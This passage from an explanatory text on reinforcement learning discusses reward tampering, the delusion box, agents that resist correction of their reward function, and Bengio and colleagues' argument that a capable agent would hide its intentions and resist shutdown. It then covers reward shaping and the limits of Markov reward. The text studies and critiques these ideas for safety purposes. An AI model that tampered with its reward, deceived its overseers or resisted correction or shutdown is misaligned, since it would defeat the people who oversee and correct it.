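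The objection is more serious for Turner's point about exploration. A planner can infer that pressing the button yields reward without ever having touched it. Keeping the robot away from the button during training therefore prevents it from forming a habit of pressing, but does not prevent it from planning to press. Any agent that people hope will solve unfamiliar problems must be able to make such inferences, so the critics regard the model-free case as less important.

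Some go further and expect any capable planner that chooses by estimated future reward to pursue reward more strictly as its estimates improve. The evidence from humans is mixed. People plan, and dopamine signals in the brain seem to train them through something like estimates of future reward. Yet some people die for others, and many say they would refuse a machine that gave them only pleasant illusions. Supporters of the view reply that people estimate their future reward badly, by imagining a few striking outcomes and roughly adding them up, so the thought of a grieving family outweighs everything else. But very clear-headed people also sacrifice their own pleasure for what they hold dear, so any link between intelligence and the pursuit of reward must be weak if it exists.

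### Byrnes's account of planners that learn

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers an agent with a predictive model of the world, learned predictions of reward and value, and a planner that acts on those predictions, each a distinct part of the program. The agent cannot query the true reward function about hypothetical events, so it learns the actual reward for an event only when the event happens.

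Byrnes describes this as an agent with desires plus a small procedure that edits them. The desires are learned scores that determine which plan the agent chooses. The procedure, which he calls a "demon", compares the score with the reward that arrives. If the agent gave an event 10 points and the reward is −5, the procedure lowers the score of whatever the agent was considering at the time. It has no understanding of the world and works by rules of thumb. Byrnes says the planner and procedure together maximise reward, but the planner alone pursues its current desires, which are generally not to maximise the reward signal.

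In a simple version of the editing procedure, the robot's predicted reward is the sum of a weight for "rubbish lands in the bin" and a weight for "the button goes down", each counted only when its event happens. After each event, the procedure shifts the weights involved by a fraction of the prediction error, which is the reward received minus the reward the robot predicted.

- Suppose the robot first trains where it can't see the button. The rubbish weight rises to 1 and predicts the reward perfectly. When the robot later sees the supervisor press the button each time, the error is already 0, so the button's weight stays at 0. The robot has no desire to press.
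- If the robot sees both events from the beginning, the two weights rise together and stop at ½ each. Pressing for ever then looks worth ½ × 8.1 ≈ 4, against 1.6 for binning, and the robot goes to the button. There it receives 1 where it predicted ½, so the button's weight rises further.
- Now let the robot from the first case knock the button by accident. The error is 1. If the procedure corrects 30% of it, the button's weight becomes 0.3 and pressing for ever looks worth about 2.4. One press was enough.

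The first case is what Byrnes calls "finders keepers", in which the desire that first predicts a reward well tends to stay because no prediction error is left to teach the agent a new one. For example, someone who learns in childhood that sweets are nice can later learn that certain neural signals accompany the niceness without starting to long for the signals. Byrnes also thinks timing matters, because the learning procedure gives credit mostly to events just before the prediction error, and the reward signal comes slightly too late for that. He therefore finds a weak drive for reward, one among several, more plausible than a drive that overrides everything else. In 2021 he wrote that a robot controlled by a button might or might not want to grab the button.

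Byrnes (2025), in *Reward button alignment*, is more definite about a case in which the designers deliberately try to make the agent want its reward button pressed. He argues that the agent would want this if it has received a few "hits", can see the press happen, already understands the world reasonably well, and has no strong competing sources of reward. Telling it about the button would not be enough, just as people become addicted to drugs by taking them, not by hearing about them. Because a press is conspicuous and comes immediately before the reward, the agent would easily learn to associate the two. Byrnes also doesn't think this would take millions of repetitions. AlphaZero needed millions of games, but a person who has eaten one good meal at a restaurant can plan how to return, including booking a table and taking the bus.

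The agent then wants the button to go down, which is an event in the world, and it may want a person to press it. Byrnes admits that he can't predict whether it would force people to press the button, build a machine to press it, or make more buttons. Its value function would have to score situations unlike any in its experience, and it would update those scores only after acting on them, when the action may be irreversible. He thinks almost any version of the outcome would be dangerous, so it is little comfort that the agent doesn't want the signal itself.

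The 2021 and 2025 essays are consistent because the later one states conditions that the earlier one left open. Both draw on the human brain to argue about hypothetical systems, and neither reports an experiment. They are useful for showing which details of a value planner's training history matter: what it could see, what it learned first, and whether it ever received reward from the exploit.

### Where the parties now agree

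Turner accepts that a search optimises reward if it scores its endpoints by the reward itself. The critics mostly accept that policy-gradient training need not produce a network that chooses actions in order to get reward. Some of them object only that this is obvious and that Turner's title claimed much more. Byrnes and Turner agree that a learned planner will usually pursue things that came before reward in its experience. Nobody in the dispute thinks that the training reward becomes the agent's goal just because the agent was trained on it.

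Turner and his critics still disagree about systems that search with learned evaluations. Turner suggests that the deciding factor is how much of the optimisation comes from search at run time, and he does not expect a tree search over a network's estimates to aim at reward. The critics expect search and better estimates to correct the network's errors. MuZero's results suggest that the answer may differ between tasks even for the same program, so it has to be measured on the agent in question, for example by observing how its behaviour changes as it gets more time to search.

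An agent's design can also change after training. If the operators of a chatbot trained by policy gradient have it write sixteen answers and send the one that a reward model scores highest, the system now uses a reward function to select each answer, although the chatbot's parameters have not changed. The classification should therefore cover the whole deployed system, including any search or ranking around the network.

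| Design | What settles the choice | Is reward computed at decision time? | What would send the robot to the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal planner | A forecast of the reward signal for each plan | Yes, as a forecast of the signal | Working out that a press produces the signal |
| Stored-function planner | A stored rule applied to each predicted future | Yes, by the stored rule | Only a rule that itself pays for presses |
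| Value planner, such as MuZero | Predicted rewards for a few steps plus a learned value | Only as learned estimates | A few rewarded presses, or a value function that generalises to the button |
| Policy-gradient robot | The action probabilities that the network computes | No, unless the network has learned to predict reward or receives it as input | Rewarded presses during training, or a learned goal that favours pressing |

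## Checking whether the argument from reward tampering applies

The office robot built as a signal planner goes to the button because it forecasts its future reward, can affect what produces that reward, and chooses the plan with the highest forecast. The argument from reward tampering applies only to agents that meet all three conditions. Its conclusion, in Everitt and colleagues' terms, is that such an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper.

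The argument also requires tampering to yield more reward than the task. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* makes this condition explicit in a short proof. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that in every state some action makes the observed reward 1, and that no honest action has an expected reward above r, where r is below 1. With discount factor γ, an agent that always tampers gets a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ), the most possible. An agent that takes one honest step and then acts optimally gets at most r + γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 − r less. If r is 0.8, each honest step reduces the agent's total from that point by at least 0.2, whatever the discount factor, so the best policy never does the task.

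The proof assumes that tampering is always available and that the agent gives up nothing to do it. For the office robot, tidying was worth about 1.6, and a button n steps away is worth 10 × 0.9ⁿ. At 17 steps the button is still slightly better, at about 1.7, but at 18 steps it is worth 1.5, so the signal planner keeps tidying. Applying the argument therefore requires estimating what this agent would give up by tampering, as well as showing that tampering is possible.

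### AIXI and the delusion box

AIXI is a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter. It starts without knowing what kind of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far. It gives a program of length l the weight 2⁻ˡ, so that shorter programs count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward under these weights. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists use it to study what a reward maximiser would do with unlimited computing power.

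In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau placed a "delusion box" between an agent of this kind and its environment. At each step, the agent can give the box a program that alters the agent's observations before they reach it. The reward is part of those observations, so the agent can program the box to give it a reward of 1 at every step.

It will do this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let p be the probability that it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most p·r̄ + (1 − p), because in a world without a box the agent might be earning the full reward of 1. Using the box is therefore better whenever

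p > 1/(2 − r̄).

An agent that expects a reward of 0.5 from honest work switches by the time p reaches two thirds, and one that expects 0.9 switches by the time p reaches about 0.91. The agent may switch much earlier, since the bound assumes that trying to use the box would earn nothing if there were no box. Success at the task delays the switch but doesn't prevent it if the agent keeps finding evidence of the box.

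Ring and Orseau also considered agents without a reward signal. One has a goal that certain observations would satisfy, and it uses the box when it can fake those observations sooner than it could bring them about. Another tries to predict its next observation, and it feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict. A third tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. Ring and Orseau argue that the ideal version of this agent would not keep using the box, because it can learn nothing about the outside world from a program it wrote itself. So an agent without a reward signal can still deceive itself if its goal can be satisfied by what reaches its senses.

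Ring and Orseau then let the environment alter the agent's own program. In a simplified case, the agent either keeps its program or turns into a simpleton that always receives 0. An optimal reward maximiser with a delusion box then receives 1 for exactly as long as its program survives, so it behaves like an agent whose only aim is to survive. This makes tampering dangerous to other people, because even an agent with a guaranteed reward has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Ring and Orseau offer these results as arguments, not rigorous theorems.

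Agents with limited computing power can also tamper with their reward. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, added new tiles to the AIXIjs grid. The original tile replaced the reward signal, and the new ones replaced the reward function, the observations, or the rule that turns the world into observations. The agents sometimes missed the opportunity to tamper, but took it consistently once they planned far enough ahead. An agent that has not tampered with its reward may therefore start doing so after an upgrade that only lengthens its planning horizon.

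### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use a modified version of their rocks-and-diamonds grid to compare ways of scoring plans. It contains one diamond and two rocks, and two numbers, D and K, determine the reward at each step:

reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + K × (rocks in the goal area).

The designers want D = 1 and K = −1, so that the agent brings the diamond and leaves the rocks. By mistake, the agent starts with D = −1 and K = 1. A person on the grid sets both numbers correctly if the agent visits their tile. Two other tiles each let the agent itself switch one of the numbers between −1 and 1.

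The agent has three plans worth comparing. Each figure below is the score per step once the objects are in place.

| Plan | Reward the agent will receive | Score by the starting function | Score by the intended function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the person and bring both rocks | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Switch D to 1 and bring all three objects | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| Visit the person and bring the diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |

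A standard reinforcement learner maximises the reward it will receive, so it switches D and collects everything. Suppose this takes ten steps longer than bringing the rocks, and ignore any reward earned on the way. If T steps remain when the rocks would have been in place, tampering yields more reward when 3 × (T − 10) > 2T, which means T > 30.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 that an agent should score every imagined future with its current reward function, even if the plan leading to that future would change the function. Of the four designs for the office robot, the stored-function planner works this way. It scores switching D at 1 and bringing the rocks at 2, so it has no reason to switch D.

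Whether it accepts correction depends on how it predicts its own later choices. Everitt and colleagues describe two versions. The first predicts, correctly, that its later choices will follow whatever function it has by then. If it visits the person, it will later want the diamond and no rocks, which its present function scores at −1. Avoiding the person scores 2. This agent walks around the person and gathers rocks. It has lost the incentive to rewrite its function and gained an incentive to protect it from correction, which Everitt and colleagues also count as a form of reward tampering. (The same incentive would make it protect a correct function from accidents.)

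The other version plans as if its present function will govern all its later choices. It predicts a score of 2 whether or not it visits the person, so a detour would only waste steps. The person happens to stand on its direct route, so the agent walks over their tile, receives the correct numbers, and gathers the diamond from then on. But it has no reason to seek correction, so if the person had stood in a far corner, it would have kept collecting rocks.

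An agent's learning rule may determine which version it resembles. Drawing on earlier analyses, Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may protect their reward function, while Q-learning may ignore future changes to it. SARSA's value estimates reflect the actions the agent goes on to take, including those it takes after a correction. Q-learning values each state as if the agent will take the action it currently estimates to be best.

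These conclusions also depend on how the reward function is connected to the world. If other people can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If a person's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, the version of the agent that predicts its later choices may make the change to see the reaction. The conclusions also require the function to score the state of the world, excluding the function's own present or future settings.

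Scoring plans with the current function also doesn't stop an agent from tampering with the function's input. In another grid, the reward is the number of diamonds in the latest camera image of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the image, like a picture taped to the lens. The agent can get the highest reward by filling the image with fake diamonds and walking to the goal area, and a fixed function that scores camera images gives that plan the highest score before the agent acts. If the agent steers by the same camera, covering the lens also deprives it of information it may need, which can discourage tampering. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes this deterrent.

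### An agent that learns its reward function while acting

Designers often cannot write down the reward they want, so they may let the agent learn it from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) showed that an agent that learns its reward function while maximising it may steer the learning towards a function that is easy to satisfy.

In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. The banker function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor function gives 1. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it asks its mother. Now suppose that asking her lowers the reward by 1 under either function. The child still asks her, because it ends up with 10 − 1 = 9, against 1 from asking its father. To get the banker function, it has chosen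 the option that is worse by both functions: 9 instead of 10 by the banker function, and 0 instead of 1 by the doctor function.

Armstrong and colleagues define two safeguards against this. They describe a learning process by the probability it gives each reward function at the end of each possible history. One safeguard is for the process to be unriggable, meaning that the expected reward function (the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities) is the same whatever the agent does.

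Their example of an unriggable process is a chess game in which a coin toss decides whether the agent plays White or Black, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards, so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. The process is unriggable because the chance of ending up with a reward for a White win is one half either way. The agent still swaps, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. Unriggable learning therefore prevents the agent from pushing the average reward function in a direction it likes, but the agent can still change which reward goes with which situation.

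A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function, or its probabilities, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. Suppose the child's parents already agree on an answer that the child doesn't know. Asking either parent then tells the child which world it is in but cannot change the answer. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

An agent can also influence its learning by avoiding information about its reward function. Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid with money in one direction, a stethoscope in the other and a penalty of 0.1 per step. In one case, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An agent that asked neither parent kept an even mixture of the two reward functions, under which walking straight to the money was worth ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, so it learned not to ask. Under the doctor reward function,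 that walk was worth −0.1, while going to the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

Their repair replaces the reward function that the agent will learn with the one it would have learned by following a fixed default behaviour. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is written in an envelope an hour from now can write one itself. If it is instead told to maximise the one that would have been there had nobody turned it on, writing its own achieves nothing. On the grid, the default was to walk to the mother, so an agent that knew she would say "doctor" went straight to the stethoscope.

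The repair makes later correction harder. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers must make many decisions in advance. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with this repair may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it had the agent followed its default behaviour. An uninfluenceable process also does not stop the agent from rushing its learning, for instance by interrogating people about their preferences.

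### Goals about the world instead of the signal

Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, defends defining an agent's utility over its model of the world instead of its observations. A cleaning robot of this kind gains nothing by closing its eyes, because its model still contains the mess. Hibbard says he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he predicts, from his model of the world, that he would stop valuing the health and family he values now. The stored-function planner avoids rewriting its function in the same way, and Hibbard's reasoning has the same drawback as the planner's, because it would also count against a change of motives that improved him.

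The method requires an accurate model. Hibbard answers that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. Majha and colleagues worry that an agent could also tamper with a model stored in its memory. The robot could edit its belief about the mess, or replace the routine that updates its beliefs. According to Everitt and colleagues' analysis, an agent has no incentive to do this if its reward function is fixed and it plans with its present model, ignoring later changes to that model. The designers must then write a function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly, which is hard if the agent is a neural network whose states nobody can interpret.

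Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, keep the reward signal but have the agent treat it as evidence about an unknown true utility function. This alone changes nothing, as they show with a chess agent that can reach either a neutral position or a lost one. It has two candidate utility functions:

- Function A, with probability 2/3, gives the neutral position 0 and the lost position −1.
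- Function B, with probability 1/3, gives the neutral position 0 and the lost position 1.

The agent can also tamper with its reward sensor so that the sensor always shows 1. If it loses on purpose and tampers with the sensor, the evidence fits only function B, under which a loss is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0, so the agent chooses to lose and tamper.

The repair allows the agent to take an action only if two forecasts agree. One is a forecast of the reward its sensor will show, and the other is of the reward it should expect given its beliefs about the utility function. If the agent fixes the sensor at 1 and loses, the first forecast gives a reward of 1 with certainty, but the second gives that reward a probability of only 1/3, so the agent may not do this. With an accurate sensor, the expected reward for losing is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, and the agent prefers the neutral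 position.

Everitt and Hutter prove that an agent under this constraint chooses as if it were maximising expected utility according to its current beliefs, so it has no incentive to deceive itself. In a toy model with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state in which the sensor showed the maximum reward, while under most settings the constraint allowed their agent to choose only states with an accurate sensor. The proof covers only one action followed by one reward. They leave longer sequences as an open question, as well as how to build the two sets of beliefs so that they agree whenever the sensor is accurate.

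### Whether a capable agent would tamper

Most of these analyses assume that the designers built an agent that chooses by a known rule. The argument is harder to assess for a system that learns its behaviour by trial and error. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that tampering is the only rational course for a sufficiently capable agent that takes reward maximisation seriously.

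Bengio and colleagues start with an agent that has received reward for satisfying many different human requests. If it understands its own training, it can see that in every case a high number was written to a certain place in a computer's memory. If it can write to that place itself, it can give itself the maximum reward at every step, even when it cannot satisfy anybody's request. People might then turn it off, so it also needs control over its power supply and over anyone who could interfere. Until it can secure that control, it does best to behave well and hide its intentions. Bengio and colleagues rely on a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne for the claim that this policy is optimal, and they call that paper's assumptions mild.

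They accept that the agent would presumably have no chance to tamper during training, and that a simple agent may associate reward only with the actions that satisfied people. But they think a smarter agent would look for the underlying cause of its past rewards and find the memory location. They call this the correct way to generalise.

The objection is that the argument shows only what the agent would predict. An agent with a good model will probably predict that writing to the memory produces a high reward, but whether it acts on that prediction depends on what it pursues, and the argument assumes an agent already motivated by reward. If tampering was impossible during training, an agent that wanted to satisfy requests and an agent that wanted a high number in memory would have received the same reward, so the reward would not have favoured either. Bengio and colleagues themselves cite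 the CoinRun agent, whose training was likewise compatible with more than one goal.

Their main analogy also supports a weaker conclusion than they draw. A bear cub does tricks for fish, and once grown it discovers that it can take the fish from the trainer's hand, so it no longer has a reason to obey. But the bear wants the fish, and it shows no interest in the brain signals that made fish a good reward. This fits Byrnes's account, in which a learned planner comes to want things that came before the reward. Such an agent may still seize what it wants by force.

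*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) gives evidence that training does not always produce the policy that gets the most reward. The agents had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Besides the reward for reaching the goal, they received a reward for relieving three artificial needs, such as the need to pick something up. Each need started at 0.5, and the reward at each step was the fall in the sum of their squares. That sum started at 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, and any later rise was penalised by as much as reversing it was rewarded, so no agent could get more than 0.75 from its needs in an episode. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, a typical shortest route, added about 0.98.

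Metoyer then gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. The best policy is to use it once or twice and still reach the goal. On each of 200 sampled layouts, the best route to the goal earned more than an agent could earn without reaching it. But while 71 of 80 PPO training runs learned the task without the reset action, only 2 did with it. The failed agents' choices stayed close to random, so they had not found a plan to maximise reward either.

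The experiment is evidence against predicting a trained agent's behaviour from the optimum of its reward. It isn't reassuring about tampering, because an easy way to tamper stopped agents from learning to finish the task, even though finishing it would have earned them more reward. A penalty of 0.1 for each use of the tampering method led agents to finish the task in every run of the key-and-door grid, but a penalty of 0.01 did so in only 3 of 20 runs. The grids are small, all the agents used one learning algorithm, and Metoyer compared the agents' behaviour with the best routes after the experiments had ended.

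Bengio and colleagues' argument is therefore well supported for agents that search for the plan with the highest forecast reward. For other agents, it shows what would happen if training had made reward their goal, so applying it requires evidence that training did this. Good behaviour so far is weak evidence that reward is not the goal, since by the same argument a capable agent that intended to tamper with its reward would also behave well until it could safely stop.

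### A checklist by design

- If the agent plans by forecasting its reward signal, check whether its model covers the machinery that produces the signal, whether it can reach that machinery, and whether tampering would still pay after the cost of getting there. If so, the argument applies in full, including the part about resisting shutdown. Repeat the check whenever the agent gets a better model or a longer planning horizon.
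- If the agent scores plans with a stored reward function, check whether it predicts that a changed function would change its later choices. If it does, expect it to resist correction. If it doesn't, expect it to accept correction without seeking it. In both cases, check whether the function reads sensors that the agent can alter.
- If the agent has a utility function over its own model of the world, check whether it can edit the model, and whether anyone has confirmed that the function interprets the model's states correctly.
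- If the agent learns its reward function while it works, check whether its actions can change the answer it gets from people or only reveal it, and whether it can gain by not asking. Freezing the reward model beforehand prevents this kind of steering but not tampering.
- If the agent plans with learned values, as MuZero does, the argument applies to the extent that its value function favours situations in which it could tamper.
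- If the agent is a policy network without a planner, the argument applies only if there is evidence that the network has learned to predict its reward and to choose by the prediction. Without that, the thing to look for is a habit of tampering left by training.

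## Working out what a change of reward can change in behaviour

When an agent misbehaves, people usually propose changing its reward. For the office robot, the change might be a penalty for pressing the button, a bonus for each step towards the bin, or a bigger reward for binned rubbish. Some changes can't affect which policy is optimal, and for some tasks no choice of reward values makes exactly the wanted behaviour optimal. A change can also make a new policy optimal without affecting the agent's behaviour, if the agent never finds that policy or doesn't use the reward when it acts.

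### Scaling, shifting and shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative number reverses the ranking. Multiplying only the reward for rubbish can change the ranking, because it changes the value of rubbish relative to the button. For a signal planner, tidying becomes the better plan once the reward for binning a piece is just over five times the reward for a press.

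Scaling rewards does affect an agent that chooses partly at random. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) considers agents that, like the model of the mouse and the cheese, take each action with probability proportional to exp(β × how good the action is). If one of two actions is better by 1 and β is 1, the agent takes it 73% of the time. Doubling all rewards raises this to 88%. Scaling also affects policies trained with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping choices varied.

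If a task never ends, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 2 per step adds 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 to the return of every policy. But suppose a robot loses 1 at every step until it reaches an exit three steps away, where the episode ends. Leaving directly gives a return of −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = −2.71 and staying for ever gives −10, so the best policy is to leave. If the designers add 2 per step, the robot gets 1 at every step until it leaves. Leaving directly then gives 2.71 and staying for ever gives 10, so the best policy is never to leave. To avoid this, the designers would have to keep giving the extra 2 per step after the robot has left, or give an equivalent single reward at the exit.

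A more useful change is potential-based shaping, which gives the agent hints on the way to a distant reward. The designers attach a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state, and replace the reward R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

At each step, potential-based shaping adds to the agent's reward the potential of the state it enters, discounted by one step, and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this does not change the optimal policy.

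Suppose a robot starts in a hall and can move to a doorway. From there it can enter an office or go back to the hall. Entering the office gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is 4 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to doorway | 0 | 0.9 × 4 − 0 = 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Doorway to office | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | 6 |
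| Doorway to hall | 0 | 0.9 × 0 − 4 = −4 | −4 |

The direct route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 without shaping and 3.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 9 with it. A trip to the doorway and back has a return of 3.6 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0, the same as before shaping. The added terms cancel because the potential added when the robot reaches a state is subtracted on the next step. Over a whole route, only −Φ(starting state) remains. This is the same for every policy, so shaping preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best.

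Suppose the designers keep the bonus of 3.6 for reaching the doorway but drop the penalty for leaving it. The direct route now earns 3.6 + 9 = 12.6, but walking back and forth forever earns 3.6/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 18.9, so the best policy never enters the office. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the result, describes a real case in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal was rewarded for progress and rode in circles instead. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, give the similar example of a marathon runner whose only aim each day is to beat the previous day's time. Unless the runner also minds getting slower, the best plan is to get slower and then improve again.

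The potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends, because the agent never leaves that state, so the potential added on entering it is never subtracted. This is also why adding a constant to every reward can change behaviour when episodes end. It is equivalent to shaping with an equal potential in every state, including the last.

### Changes that are harmless in one environment

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other added reward may make a different policy optimal unless one knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that the proof assumes complete transition dynamics and that later work used weaker assumptions.

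In a single known environment, many more changes are harmless. Skalse and colleagues give an exact test for finite environments that run without end. A new reward R′ has the same optimal actions as the old one if and only if we can assign each state s a number Ψ(s) such that, for every action,

expected value of [R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. Ψ is then the optimal value function for the new reward. In the three-state example, for instance, the designers could fine the robot any amount for going back from the doorway to the hall, since the best route never does that. They could also move reward between the possible results of a single action. If pushing a door leads to either of two rooms equally often, adding 1 for arriving in one and subtracting 1 for arriving in the other changes nothing. And they can set any reward at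 all for a transition that never occurs.

A change of reward that leaves the optimal policies the same in one environment can greatly alter behaviour in another. In a simulator where doors never jam, a reward function that gives 100 for pushing a door that then jams has the same optimal policies as one that gives nothing for it. In a real building, the first function would lead the robot to look for faulty doors. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever an action has different results in two environments, a change that leaves the optimal policies the same in the first can give the action any expected reward in the second. A claim that a change preserves the optimal policies therefore applies to a particular environment, unless the change is positive scaling or potential-based shaping.

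Penalising the robot for turning back also changes the ranking of the suboptimal policies, because it lowers the return of every policy that turns back. Skalse and colleagues note that this may matter in practice, because many learning algorithms stop at a policy that isn't optimal.

A change of reward can alter the optimal behaviour even if it keeps rewards in the same order. Suppose the agent chooses between a certain reward of 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing. The gamble is better, with an expected reward of 2.5. If the designers replace every reward with its square root, the order stays the same, but the certain reward is now worth 1.41 and the gamble 1.12. This is a problem for reward models fitted to human choices. If people compare outcomes without ever making a mistake, their choices show only which outcome is better, and in some environments with chance events that is too little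 to determine the optimal policy. Mistakes can supply the missing information if people err more often when two options are close in value, and do so according to a known formula, because the frequency of their errors then shows how far apart the options are.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

The reward that pays an agent for following a given policy makes any single policy optimal, so it can seem that the right reward could produce any behaviour. The difficulty comes when a designer wants to allow several policies, or to rank them. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and must convey it to a learner, Bob, through a reward function that depends only on the current step. They consider three kinds of task:

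- Alice accepts a certain set of policies and rejects the others.
- Alice ranks policies, perhaps leaving some unranked. In a grid with a goal and a fire, she may want to say that standing still is better than walking into the fire, which naming the best policy would not convey.
- Alice ranks trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions of a fixed length. For example, she may want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that a halfway point within twenty.

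A reward expresses the task if the expected returns from the starting state rank the policies, or the trajectories, in the order Alice wants. Abel and colleagues prove that, for each kind of task, some cases have no Markov reward that does this. Two small examples with two states and two actions show why.

In one of them, Alice accepts only a policy that keeps Bob in the left state forever and would take a particular action in the right state. Bob never reaches the right state, so a policy that differs only there always has the same return. Alice's request is arguably at fault, since the two policies never behave differently.

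The other example has a perfectly sensible rule: take a different action in each state. Suppose a robot alternates between two rooms whatever it does and plays one of two tunes in each. Its owner wants different tunes in the two rooms and doesn't mind which goes where. Let pᵢ be the reward for tune i in the first room and qⱼ the reward for tune j in the second. The return from the first room is

V(i, j) = (pᵢ + γqⱼ)/(1 − γ²).

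So V(1, 2) + V(2, 1) = V(1, 1) + V(2, 2), because both sides contain the same four rewards. The two acceptable policies can't both have higher values than the two unacceptable ones, whatever rewards the owner picks. Abel and colleagues show that no reward can express the rule, whatever the discount factor and however the agent moves between the two states. They give a similar rule for a grid, "always move in the same direction", where four policies are acceptable and any mixture of them is unacceptable.

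A reward can express more tasks if the acceptable policies needn't be equally good. Suppose the owner allows anything except tune 2 in both rooms. With a reward of 1 for tune 1, 0 for tune 2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the three acceptable policies have returns of 10, 5.3 and 4.7, and the unacceptable one has a return of 0. By the same sum, no reward can make the three acceptable policies equally good without making the fourth equal to them. A robot trained on this reward will tend towards tune 1 in both rooms, which the owner allowed but didn't ask for.

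Abel and Ho summarise the result as showing that every finite environment has a set of policies that no Markov reward expresses. The 2021 theorem shows only that some environments have such a set. The stronger claim fails for an environment with one state, where each policy is a single action. Giving the acceptable actions equal reward and the others less expresses any set of policies there.

### How often this happens

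Abel and colleagues also provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. It considers the acceptable policies and their neighbours, meaning the rejected policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. For each of these policies, it calculates how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. It then uses linear programming, a standard method for satisfying many linear inequalities at once, to look for rewards under which the acceptable policies beat all the neighbours. Checking the neighbours is enough because any rejected policy can be improved one state at a time until it becomes optimal, and it must be a neighbour at some point along the way.

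Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting and ran the algorithm on each set. By default, the environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions, and each set held two of the 81 possible policies. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. More were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others than when they also had to be equally good. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger and as the policies in them became less alike. Abel and colleagues warn that these trends may be specific to the environments they chose. People also don't choose tasks at random, so the experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are common among all possible tasks, but it doesn't show how often a designer will want one.

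A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will work in may also be unable to express a task with a single reward function that depends only on the state. Abel and colleagues describe two environments with two states each. In one, the first action keeps the agent where it is and the second moves it to the other state. In the other, these effects are swapped. The task is to take the first action in state 1 and the second in state 2, which leads the agent to settle in state 1 in the first environment and state 2 in the second. A reward that depends only on the state can express the task in either environment but not in both, since it would have to favour each state over the other. Rewarding the actions themselves would solve this example.

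### Memory and several rewards

The owner of the musical robot can get the desired behaviour by adding the last tune to the state and giving a reward of 1 whenever the robot plays a different one. Either acceptable pattern then earns 1 at every step after the first, for a return of 9, and every other pattern earns less. The reward is again Markov, but over a larger set of states. Recording one tune adds few states, but recording a long history adds many. A record of the last ten tunes has 1,024 possible values, and the agent has to learn what to do for each. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards.

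Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, keeps the states as they are and uses several rewards, each with a minimum return that an acceptable policy must reach. For the two tunes, two rewards are enough. Tune 1 earns 0 on both, and tune 2 earns 1 on the first and −1 on the second. A policy must reach a return of at least 2 on the first reward and at least −8 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four policies fare as follows:

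| Policy | Return on the first reward | Return on the second reward | Meets both minimums? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tune 1 in both rooms | 0 | 0 | No |
| Tune 1, then tune 2 | 4.7 | −4.7 | Yes |
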